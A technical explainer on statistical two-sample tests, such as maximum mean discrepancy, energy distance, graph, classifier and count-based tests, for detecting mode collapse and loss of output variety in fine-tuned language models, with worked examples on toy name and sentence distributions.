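# Statistical tests for detecting mode collapse and narrowing in fine-tuned language models

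## Output distributions, narrowing and two-sample testing

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, write in a certain style or do a particular job. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, which can improve the typical response but also reduce the variety of responses. To test for this narrowing, an analyst compares the reference model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study, with the tuned model.

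Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in example responses, so that with enough data the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the examples. Preference or reward training uses scores or comparisons of responses to shift probability towards those that people or a scoring model prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of this training. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

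Detecting a loss of range requires comparing many responses. A story with a heroine named Elara may be perfectly good, but it is a problem if story after story has an Elara. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from the same set of stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

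Accuracy scores miss the loss for the same reason. They average over individual answers, so they don't measure how similar the answers are to each other. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, simulated five weekly batches of 100 outputs in which the number of output categories fell from 20 to 8 and then to 3, while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. Pandey chose those accuracy figures as an input, so the simulation illustrates the point but is not evidence about real systems.

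Mode collapse is the usual name for a severe loss of range, where a "mode" is a kind of response that has high probability. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model whose output could become more repetitive the longer it trained. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied the term to language models after analyzing 4,374 stories. It found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote more generic and repetitive fiction than earlier models, and that its stories hardly changed when the prompt named a different author.

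### The output distribution

A model's output distribution for a prompt x gives the probability of every possible response y under fixed sampling settings. This probability is P(y | x) for the reference model and Q(y | x) for the tuned model. For a set of prompts, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also gives each prompt a probability π(x), for example 1/25 for each of 25 prompts, and compares π(x)P(y | x) with π(x)Q(y | x). Each product is the probability of drawing prompt x and then getting response y. The products all match only if the two models have the same output distribution for every prompt in the set, and a match implies nothing about prompts outside it.

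Such a distribution is too large to write out. Meta's Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens at each step, so there are more than 10^255 possible 50-token responses. The analyst therefore has to work from many samples per prompt. Many benchmark audits instead decode greedily, taking the most likely token at every step. Gao and colleagues point out that this checks only whether the most likely tokens agree and leaves the rest of the distribution unexamined.

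The settings belong to the definition because each of them changes the probabilities without any change to the model:

- Temperature rescales the model's raw scores before software converts them into probabilities. Below 1, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones.
- Truncation discards unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.
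- The length limit decides where a response stops, and so which differences have room to appear.
- The system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) and the chat template that wraps the conversation are part of what the model responds to.

Gao and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, and stopped responses at 50 tokens for Wikipedia passages and at 250 for code and general instructions. They also found that the default template for Llama 3.1 in a widely used software library inserts the current date, so samples collected on different days would come from slightly different prompts. Temperature matters even more, because their test easily detected a change of temperature alone. An evaluation with mismatched temperatures can therefore show a difference that the fine-tuning did not cause.

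### Kinds of narrowing

Suppose a reference model, when asked for a first name, gives each of ten names with probability 0.1. One tuned version, the five-name model, gives only five of those names, each with probability 0.2. Another, the replacement model, keeps five of the original names and replaces the other five with new ones, so that all ten names still have probability 0.1. One answer from each model would not help anyone tell them apart, since every answer is an acceptable first name.

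Narrowing is any loss of range in the tuned model's outputs relative to the reference model's. The five-name model has narrowed. The replacement model has lost just as many of the old names, but its range has shifted without shrinking. Mode collapse is severe narrowing, in which a few kinds of response account for most of the probability.

Milder narrowing can take two forms. In a contraction, responses become more alike, but no kind of response has to disappear. For example, a model may still write both sad and funny stories but word them all more similarly. In a mode drop, of which the five-name model is a pure example, some kinds of response vanish or become rare, and the others change only by gaining the lost probability.

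Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, defined both ideas as exact operations on embeddings of images, audio and music. An embedding is a vector placed so that similar items lie close together. Their contraction moves every point x to μ + (1 − s)(x − μ), where μ is the sample mean, so with s = 0.1 each point moves 10% closer to the centre. A variant pulls each point towards the centre of its own cluster, which makes items of the same kind more alike but keeps the kinds apart. To simulate a mode drop, they sorted the points into ten clusters and deleted half of the largest one.

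The last definition concerns which responses a model gives at all. Without truncation, a language model assigns some tiny probability to every token, so every string within the length limit is possible. A model's support is therefore the set of responses that it gives with more than a stated minimum probability, say 0.01 for the names. (Every exact long text falls below any practical minimum, so the analyst has to count kinds of response instead.) The subset relation holds when the tuned model's support lies inside the reference model's and is smaller. It holds for the five-name model and fails for the replacement model. Narrowing does not guarantee the subset relation. A tuned model that gave three new names, each a third of the time, would be much narrower than the reference model but share none of its names.

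### Collision probability

A single number captures much of what "range" means here. The collision probability C is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. If response i has probability pᵢ, both draws produce it with probability pᵢ², so

C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

C is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the reference model, 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 for the five-name model, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 again for the replacement model. Skobelev and colleagues also use 1/C as an effective number of choices, which is the number of equally likely responses that would give the same C.

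| Model | Names given | Collision probability | Effective choices | Subset relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 old, at 0.1 each | 0.1 | 10 | – |
| Five-name | 5 old, at 0.2 each | 0.2 | 5 | holds |
| Replacement | 5 old and 5 new, at 0.1 each | 0.1 | 10 | fails |

The collision ratio is one model's collision probability divided by another's. Here it is 2 for the five-name model and 1 for the replacement model. Skobelev and colleagues divide by the collision probability of a target population, such as human survey respondents. They call a ratio above 1 mode collapse, a looser use of the term than the one above, and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion. Both occur in their data, and fine-tuning can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them.

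The analyst estimates C from a sample of N responses. If name i appears cᵢ times, the estimate is the sum of cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) over all names, divided by N(N − 1), which is the share of pairs that match. Both responses in a pair must come from the same prompt, because mixing prompts would add the differences between questions to the differences between answers. Exact matches are too rare to count for stories or programs, so a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two outputs, replaces the exact match. C then becomes the expected similarity of two independent responses.

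C's weakness as a summary is that it gives the reference model and the replacement model the same value. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the same problem when they gave models a list of names to avoid, because the previously common names became less frequent and new ones replaced them. They therefore split the sum into a part from names already common in a model's ordinary output (2% or more of characters) and a part from all other names. In the example, the replacement model's 0.1 splits into 0.05 from old names and 0.05 from new ones, while the five-name model's 0.2 comes entirely from old names.

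### Testing whether two samples differ

Two batches of samples from the same model will differ by chance. A two-sample test checks whether the difference between two batches is larger than chance would explain. In the standard formulation, used for instance in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the analyst has independent samples from distributions P and Q and tests the null hypothesis H₀: P = Q against the alternative H₁: P ≠ Q. The test needs a statistic, a number computed from the two samples that tends to grow as P and Q become more different. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

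A permutation test finds that probability by shuffling. Suppose 100 answers from the reference model contain each of its names ten times, and 100 answers from the five-name model contain each of its names twenty times. The statistic is the absolute difference between the two estimated collision probabilities.

1. Compute the statistic on the samples as they stand. The estimates are 0.091 and 0.192, so the gap is 0.101.
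2. Pool the 200 answers and ignore which model each came from.
3. Shuffle the pool, deal it into two groups of 100 and compute the gap again. Each group now holds about fifteen of every surviving name and five of every lost one, so both estimates lie near 0.12 and the gap is typically about 0.01.
4. Repeat the shuffle w times. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used 500 shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the original one, call that number b, and compute p = (b + 1)/(w + 1).
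6. Reject the null hypothesis if p is no larger than a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05.

In this case practically no shuffle reaches 0.101, so b = 0 and p = 1/501, about 0.002. If the two models had the same distribution, the original labelling would be one random arrangement among many, no more likely than the others to produce an unusually large gap. The formula therefore counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles by adding 1 to both counts, as in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014). Software often leaves out the added 1. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), the omission understates p-values by about 1/w, often raises the false-alarm rate and lets programs report a p-value of exactly zero, which a test over all possible arrangements could never produce. With several prompts and a fixed number of answers to each, the shuffling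 should stay within each prompt.

Level and power describe how well a test works. Level is the rate at which the test rejects when nothing has changed, and the threshold of 0.05 is meant to hold that rate at 5%. Analysts can check this by testing a model against itself. When Gao and colleagues did so for eight models, their test rejected in 4% to 7% of runs. Power is the rate at which the test rejects when a given change is present. Unlike level, power depends on the kind of change, its size and the number of samples, so a statement that a test "has 80% power" means little unless it specifies all three.

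A test based on the collision gap easily detects the five-name model, but it would seldom reject for the replacement model, however many names the analyst collected, because the reference and replacement models both have a collision probability of 0.1. An omnibus test uses a statistic meant to respond to any kind of difference between P and Q, so the analyst need not guess beforehand how the tuned model might have changed. Gao and colleagues note that tests able to detect every difference given enough data may have low power in small samples. For example, a test that counts exact matches between long responses may find no two responses alike anywhere in the data. An omnibus test should reject for both the five-name model and the replacement model, whose distances from the reference model can even be equal, so a rejection does not show whether the range has shrunk.

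P-values are also easy to misread. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* begins its list of misinterpretations of single p-values with the belief that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It cannot be that probability, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis. In a safety check, it is more harmful to treat a failure to reject as proof that fine-tuning changed nothing. Gao and colleagues compared Google's Gemma-2 9B with a copy whose weights they had rounded to 8 bits, using about ten samples for each of 25 prompts. Their test rejected in 6% of runs, the same rate as when they compared the model with itself. The rounding had altered the model, but the test could not detect the change at that sample size. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* says that supporting a claim of sameness requires Bayesian methods or an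 equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin.

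## How the main omnibus tests are computed

The collision gap only compares each model's answers with other answers from the same model. An omnibus test also compares answers across the two models. The main families of tests do this with average similarities or distances, neighbour counts, a trained classifier or frequency tables. Each produces a single statistic, and shuffling can provide its p-value.

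### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, based their test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It combines three averages of a kernel k:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent responses from the reference model, Y and Y′ are independent responses from the tuned model, and E is the average over pairs of responses. The first two terms are the kernel versions of the two models' collision probabilities. The last term measures how similar one model's responses are to the other's. If the models have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

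A kernel of this sort corresponds to describing each response by a list of features, and MMD is the distance between the two models' average lists. With the exact-match kernel, which is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, a model's average list is its list of response probabilities. MMD² is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all responses, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' probabilities for response i. For the five-name model, the probabilities of all ten names change by 0.1, so MMD² is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. For the replacement model, five old names lose 0.1 each and five new names gain 0.1 each, so MMD² is again 0.1.

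To estimate MMD² from m reference responses and n tuned responses, the analyst replaces each expectation with an average over pairs in the samples:

MMD²ᵤ = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

The first two sums leave out the pairs in which i = j. A response is perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would push the estimate upwards. Without them the estimate is unbiased (right on average), although it can be negative in a particular sample. When both samples are the same size, a simpler version also leaves out the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that this version is also unbiased, but that its value depends on the order of the responses.

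Suppose the reference model wrote "a king slept" and "the queen sang", and the tuned model wrote "my cat slept" and "my cat purred". The kernel is the share of positions at which two strings have the same word.

| | the queen sang | my cat slept | my cat purred |
|---|---|---|---|
| a king slept | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the queen sang | | 0 | 0 |
| my cat slept | | | 2/3 |

1. The one pair within the reference sample has similarity 0.
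2. The one pair within the tuned sample has similarity 2/3.
3. Of the four pairs between the samples, one has similarity 1/3 and the others 0, so the average is 1/12.
4. The estimate is 0 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/12 = 1/2.

Four strings can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The other two splits give 0 and −1/2, so the original split has the largest value, but its p-value is 1/3. No result from samples this small could reach a p-value of 0.05. With four outputs from each model there are 35 splits, and the smallest possible p-value drops to 1/35, or about 0.029.

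The word "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition. A smooth function can assign a score to every possible response, and the average score may differ between the two models. MMD is the largest difference that any such function of limited size can produce. Gretton and colleagues call the function that produces it the witness function. Up to a constant, the witness function scores each response by its average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the tuned sample. After a rejection, the analyst can sort the responses by this score to see which are most typical of each model. In the example, "the queen sang" has the highest score and "my cat purred" the lowest.

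Shuffling is the usual way to get a p-value, but Gao and colleagues mostly simulated the null hypothesis directly. They drew both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and checked how often the statistic was at least as large as the observed one. This needs many extra responses, but the analyst can reuse the simulations for every tuned version tested with the same prompts and sample size. Gao and colleagues found that shuffling gave similar power.

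Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that are valid for any pair of distributions and need no resampling, but they are very cautious. With 100 answers from each model and a kernel between 0 and 1, their better threshold for the estimate that includes self-comparisons is an MMD² of about 0.24. The five-name sample from the permutation example gives only 0.1, so the test would not reject, even though shuffled versions of that sample typically give about 0.02.

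The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. With 250 responses from each model, there are about 125,000 pairs to compare. Software only needs to compare them once, because shuffling changes the labels but not the similarities. For very large samples, Gretton and colleagues describe a faster version that uses each response only once but gives a noisier estimate.

### How the kernel defines a difference

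Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give two answers that recommend the same treatment: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The kernel determines whether these count as similar.

- The exact-match kernel gives 0, as it would for any two different strings.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Taking words as tokens, it also gives 0 here, because every shared word has moved to a different position.
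- The all-substrings kernel takes every possible run of tokens, multiplies the number of times it appears in one response by the number of times it appears in the other, and adds up the products. The answers share the run "targeted radiation therapy", which contains three single words, two pairs and one triple, so the kernel gives 6.
- The Gaussian kernel works on embeddings and equals exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It gives a value near 1 if the embedding model places paraphrases close together.

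If fine-tuning only made a model prefer the second phrasing, a test with any of the first three kernels could reject, given enough samples. A test with the Gaussian kernel might not, which may be what the developer of a medical assistant wants. Rauba and colleagues similarly note that their own test, which uses the cosine similarity of embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them), detects only differences that show up in those similarity scores.

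A kernel can also be too coarse. Gao and colleagues mention one that compares responses only by whether they pass an automatic check, such as the tests for a programming problem. MMD then compares only the two models' accuracy, so it misses any loss of variety among correct programs.

For some kernels, including exact match and all-substrings, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is not true of the Hamming kernel, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference model writes "king slept" or "queen sang", each half the time, and the tuned model writes "king sang" or "queen slept", each half the time. The models never write the same sentence, but each word has the same frequency at each position in both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the Hamming kernel is fast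 and works well on small samples. The all-substrings kernel avoids the limitation but was so slow that they cut their simulations for it from 1,000 to 100.

The Hamming kernel also pads short responses with a special token up to the length limit. Matching padding adds to the similarity score, so two short responses look alike partly because they are short. A change in typical length can therefore make the test reject, even if nothing else has changed.

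Given enough samples, a test with the Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions of embedding vectors, but it cannot distinguish texts that the embedding model maps to the same vector.

The estimate also depends on the bandwidth σ. It goes to zero as σ approaches zero, because every response is then similar only to itself, and as σ becomes very large, because all responses then look equally similar. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample, and *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still calls this a common choice. Shuffling the labels does not change the median, so a permutation test remains valid. However, the median can be a poor choice for detecting narrowing. When most pairs of stories have different plots, the median reflects the distance between plots. The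 kernel then gives nearly the same high score to two near-copies as to two quite different tellings of one plot, so a contraction among those tellings would barely change MMD.

### Energy distance

Energy distance uses distances where MMD uses similarities. For a distance d, it is

2 E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′)

The energy distance is large when responses differ more between the two models than within them. If distance is the share of word positions that differ, the four strings have an average distance of 11/12 between the samples and average distances of 1 and 1/3 within them. The estimate is therefore 2 × 11/12 − 1 − 1/3 = 1/2.

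That is the same value as MMD² gave, because the distance is 1 minus the kernel and the ones cancel. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved more generally that every MMD is an energy distance for some choice of d, and every energy distance is an MMD for some kernel, as long as d is of "negative type". This condition prevents the energy distance between two distributions from being negative. Straight-line distance between embeddings satisfies it, but an improvised score, such as a judge model's rating of how different two stories are, may not.

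Running both an energy test and an MMD test amounts to running the same kind of test twice with different kernels. Energy distance is convenient because it uses straight-line distance, which has no bandwidth to set.

### Graph tests

Graph tests use only information about which responses are close neighbours. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, traces them to a test for single numbers, which sorts the pooled values and counts how often the sample label changes along the sequence. In 1979 Friedman and Rafsky extended the idea to data with many dimensions by replacing the sorted sequence with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the pooled responses with the smallest total length.

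The Friedman–Rafsky statistic is the number of links that join a reference response to a tuned one. If the models have the same distribution, the samples are well mixed and the expected number is 2mn/(m + n). A much smaller number is evidence of a difference.

Response lengths make a simple example. Suppose four reference responses have 40, 80, 120 and 160 words, and four tuned responses have 85, 95, 105 and 115. Both averages are 100. For single numbers, the tree just links each value to the next:

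40 – 80 – **85** – **95** – **105** – **115** – 120 – 160

The tuned lengths are in bold. Of the seven links, only 80–85 and 115–120 join the two samples, while random labelling would give four such links on average. There are 70 ways to assign four reference labels and four tuned labels to these values, and 8 of them give two or fewer links between the samples, so the p-value is 8/70, or about 0.11.

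The nearest-neighbour version, which Chen credits to Schilling (1986) and Henze (1988), links each response to its k closest neighbours. A common statistic counts the neighbours that come from the same sample as the response, and a large count is evidence of a difference. With k = 1 in the example, four of the eight nearest neighbours come from the same sample, compared with 3.4 expected if the samples did not differ. This is very weak evidence of the narrower spread of the tuned lengths, and the tree gave somewhat stronger evidence. Both statistics combine the links within the reference sample with those within the tuned sample, and Chen explains that changes in the two can cancel out when one model's outputs are more spread out than the other's.

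Like the similarities in MMD, the tree does not depend on the labels, so software builds it once and then reshuffles the labels. Most of the computation goes into the pairwise distances. Hamming distances take few values, so they often tie, and many different trees can then be equally short. The analyst has to break ties without looking at the labels or use a distance that rarely produces them.

### Classifier tests

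A classifier test trains a model to tell the two samples apart and checks whether it succeeds on responses it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of responses from both models, and label the reference responses 0 and the tuned responses 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled responses and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
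3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing. If the models have the same distribution, the number of correct labels follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

With 100 held-out responses, the test rejects at the 5% level if the classifier labels at least 59 correctly. The held-out set is essential because a flexible classifier can memorize its training responses and separate them perfectly even if both samples come from the same model.

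Training the classifier on more responses leaves fewer for the test. If a classifier is right 60% of the time, the approximate formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives a power of 64% with 100 held-out responses and 89% with 200. But taking the extra 100 responses from the training set may make the classifier less accurate. A simple classifier needs less training data but misses complicated patterns.

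Lopez-Paz and Oquab mostly used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units as the classifier. In one experiment, it had to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. The classifier test rejected the null hypothesis in every run for all five pairs of topics, compared with 88% to 100% of runs for the quadratic-time MMD test. Light fine-tuning usually changes a model's outputs far less than papers differ between topics, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well the tests detect subtle changes.

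The classifier learns which differences separate the samples, so the analyst does not have to pick a kernel, although the input still has to be some representation of the text. In an evaluation for narrowing, the classifier can learn differences that have nothing to do with variety. If the tuned model starts every answer with "Certainly", the classifier can reach nearly perfect accuracy from that word alone, whether or not the answers have become less varied. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the responses that the classifier labels most confidently and the features it relies on. This would reveal the opening word, which the analyst could remove before training the classifier again.

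### Tests on counts and single features

When responses fall into a manageable number of categories, the analyst can compare frequencies directly. Such tests are called multinomial tests. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers of times response i appears among N reference responses and N tuned responses. Gao and colleagues tried two statistics:

L1 = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / N

χ² = Σ [(aᵢ − bᵢ)² − aᵢ − bᵢ] / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

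(They multiply the second by N², which does not change the p-value.) Subtracting aᵢ and bᵢ removes roughly what chance alone would add to each squared difference.

If we draw 100 answers from each of the first-name models and every name appears exactly as often as expected, L1 is 1 for both the five-name model and the replacement model. The χ² statistic, however, is about 57 for the five-name model and 85 for the replacement model. χ² divides by each name's total count, so a name that appears in only one sample adds more to it than a name whose frequency doubles. The replacement model has ten such single-sample names, compared with five for the five-name model.

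Both statistics fail for long texts. If no two responses in the pooled sample are identical, L1 is 2 and χ² is 0 for every possible shuffle, so the p-value is always 1. The analyst can avoid this by grouping responses into categories, for instance by clustering the pooled embeddings without using the labels. The grouping determines what the test can detect, much as a kernel does. If every response moves towards the centre of its own cluster, the counts stay the same and the test cannot detect this narrowing. More and smaller clusters would reveal more of the movement, but Gretton and colleagues note that dividing a high-dimensional space soon leaves too few points in each cell.

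The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number per response, such as its length. For each value z, it takes the share of reference responses at or below z and the share of tuned responses at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

For the eight lengths above, half of the reference responses have 80 words or fewer and none of the tuned responses do, so the gap at 80 is 0.5. No other gap is larger, so D = 0.5. A comparison of averages would have found no difference. For continuous features, a standard large-sample formula gives the p-value whatever the underlying distribution. Lengths and other whole-number features often have ties, and a permutation test is safer when they do.

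Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied this test to one text feature at a time, including sentiment and range of vocabulary. Among other material, they generated 2,000 fictional reviews from each of five OpenAI models. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten features and an overall threshold of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value below 0.005. They also used Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over all the features and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. This method assumes the tests are independent, but features of the same texts are usually related.

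The test is omnibus only with respect to the chosen feature. Vocabulary range, for example, measures variety within a single text, so a model that wrote the same richly worded review every time would score highly even though its output distribution had collapsed to a single response.

### Comparing and shuffling within prompts

When there is more than one prompt, all of these tests can miss changes if the answers are pooled across prompts. Suppose the reference model always answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and the tuned model does the opposite. If each question comes up equally often, both pooled samples are half "yes" and half "no", so any test on the pooled answers would find no difference even though every answer has changed.

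Gao and colleagues avoid this by setting the similarity of two responses to zero unless they answer the same prompt. The result is in effect an average of the separate MMD² values for each prompt. (For m equally likely prompts it is 1/m of that average, although their paper prints the two as equal. The factor does not affect the p-value, but it matters to anyone comparing reported distances between evaluations with different numbers of prompts.)

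A permutation test must also shuffle labels only within each prompt. The test is valid only if the responses are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data. Rauba and colleagues state this assumption for a single prompt, where it holds because all the responses come from one distribution. It does not hold across a fixed set of prompts. Suppose two identical models answer a poetry prompt and a coding prompt, but the reference sample has 80 poems and 20 programs and the tuned sample has 20 poems and 80 programs. Shuffling everything together would produce groups of about 50 poems and 50 programs each. The original split is far more uneven, so a test that compared poems with programs would reject the null hypothesis even though the models are the same.

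Gao and colleagues do shuffle all their prompt–response pairs together, but in their design each sample draws its prompts at random from the same list, so whole pairs are exchangeable. An evaluation with a fixed number of responses per prompt should proceed as follows:

1. For each prompt, compute MMD² between the reference responses and the tuned responses to that prompt.
2. Average the values over the prompts.
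3. Shuffle the labels separately within each prompt, keeping the number of responses from each model the same, and compute the average again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the p-value from the averages as in a single-prompt permutation test.

This gives a single p-value for the whole set of prompts. The shuffle must move whole responses, not similarity scores, because each response contributes to many scores and the scores are therefore correlated, as Rauba and colleagues point out. The procedure also needs at least two responses per prompt from each model; otherwise there are no pairs within a sample to average.

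The other families of tests can follow the same pattern. A graph test can build a separate tree for each prompt and add up the links that join responses from different models. For a classifier test, the training and held-out sets should each contain equal numbers of responses from the two models for every prompt, or the classifier could learn to recognize the prompt instead of the model. The analyst can then get a p-value by shuffling the held-out labels within prompts, without retraining the classifier.

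| Test | Input | Cost | Differences it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | A kernel on text or embeddings | All pairs of responses | Any difference in the features behind the kernel |
| Energy distance | A distance of negative type, usually between embeddings | All pairs of responses | As for MMD with the matching kernel |
| Friedman–Rafsky | A distance with few ties | All pairs, plus building a tree | Samples that occupy separate regions |
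| Nearest-neighbour count | A distance and a number of neighbours k | All pairs of responses | Local clusters of responses from one model |
| Classifier | Text or embeddings, with enough responses to train on | One training run | Any pattern that the classifier can learn |
| L1 and χ² | Repeated short answers, or categories | One count of the responses | Changes in how often each category appears |
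| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One number per response | Sorting the values | Any change in the distribution of that number |

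## Which differences a test can find with a limited sample

A test is consistent against a difference if its power at a fixed level approaches 100% as the samples grow. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that permutation tests with a suitable kernel or distance are consistent against every fixed difference. But consistency guarantees nothing about a test's power at any particular sample size, and an evaluation may have only 100 responses to each prompt.

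Radzikowski and Modrzejewski drew samples from two 768-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean but a 5% difference in scale along a quarter of the dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel whose σ² equalled the median squared distance, the MMD test rejected in 10% of runs with 500 points per sample, 46% with 2,000 and 100% with 6,000. With σ² set to a twentieth of that value, it rejected in every run with 500 points. Both versions are consistent, but the narrower kernel needs far fewer points to detect this difference reliably.

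### A limit on every test

A different kernel can improve power against some changes, but no test has good power against small changes of every kind. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved this limit for when the analyst knows the reference distribution exactly and has a sample from the distribution being tested.

The result concerns directions of change, which are patterns of increases and decreases in probability that add up to zero. For example, if the reference model gives ten names equal probability, five could rise from 0.1 to 0.12 while the other five fall to 0.08. Two directions are orthogonal if their relative changes are uncorrelated under the reference distribution. There are only nine mutually orthogonal directions for ten names, but vastly more for the stories a model can write.

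The size K of a small change depends on both the probabilities and the number n of tuned responses:

K² ≈ n Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

In the example the sum is 10 × 0.02² / 0.1 = 0.04, so 100 answers give K = 2. For any set of orthogonal directions and changes of size up to K, Janssen's bound is

Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

where α is the level and the sum runs over the directions. With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5. An analyst who suspected those five names in advance could simply count them, and would detect the change about 64% of the time. No test can do that well everywhere. At most 12 orthogonal directions can have a power of 50% or more. Across 100 directions, at least one must have a power of 21% or less, and across 1,000 directions the figure drops to 10%. Janssen, in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, likewise found that the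 best achievable average power becomes flat as the number of directions grows.

How a test works determines which differences it detects best. According to Janssen, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive mainly to shifts in the median. If fine-tuning makes response lengths cluster more tightly around the same median, the test is less likely to detect the change.

The proof uses a Gaussian shift model, which describes how such tests behave in large samples when the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and K therefore stays constant. Janssen also constructs a family of distributions for which the bound holds at every sample size. The limit also applies to two-sample tests, because an analyst who has only a sample from the reference model knows less than the theorem assumes.

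Omnibus tests are still useful, because the limit matters only for changes that are hard to detect even with a test designed for them. For the five-name model, K is 10 with 100 answers, which makes the bound too large to rule anything out. Janssen shows that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's power approaches 100% if the change shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In large samples the test also has some power beyond its level in every direction, whereas a test that is optimal for one direction has no power beyond its level against orthogonal changes. An omnibus test is therefore a reasonable safeguard against large, unexpected changes, but a targeted test is better for a small change of a known kind.

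### What the Gaussian and cubic kernels measure

A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth strongly favours differences in means. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive this by expanding the kernel for large σ, where D is the distance between two embeddings:

exp(−D²/2σ²) = 1 − D²/2σ² + D⁴/8σ⁴ − …

MMD² adds the average of this expression within each sample and subtracts twice its average between the samples. Each term of the expansion can be treated separately.

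1. The constants cancel, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.
2. Let V_P and V_Q be the total variances, meaning the variances of all coordinates added up. The average of D² is 2V_P within the reference model, 2V_Q within the tuned model, and V_P + V_Q + ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² between them, where μ_P and μ_Q are the means. The variances cancel, which leaves ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/σ².
3. Covariances first appear in the D⁴ term. For normal distributions with equal means, this term comes to [(V_P − V_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²]/4σ⁴. Here Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, and ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

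Suppose the reference embeddings are normal with 768 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The median heuristic then sets σ² to about 1,536. With 100 responses from each model, the estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

| Change in the tuned model | Leading term of MMD² | Multiple of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The mean moves by a tenth of √V_P | 0.0050 | 10 |
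| Every response moves 10% closer to the mean | 0.0023 | 4 |
| Half the coordinates stop varying and the variance of the others doubles | 0.00016 | 0.3 |

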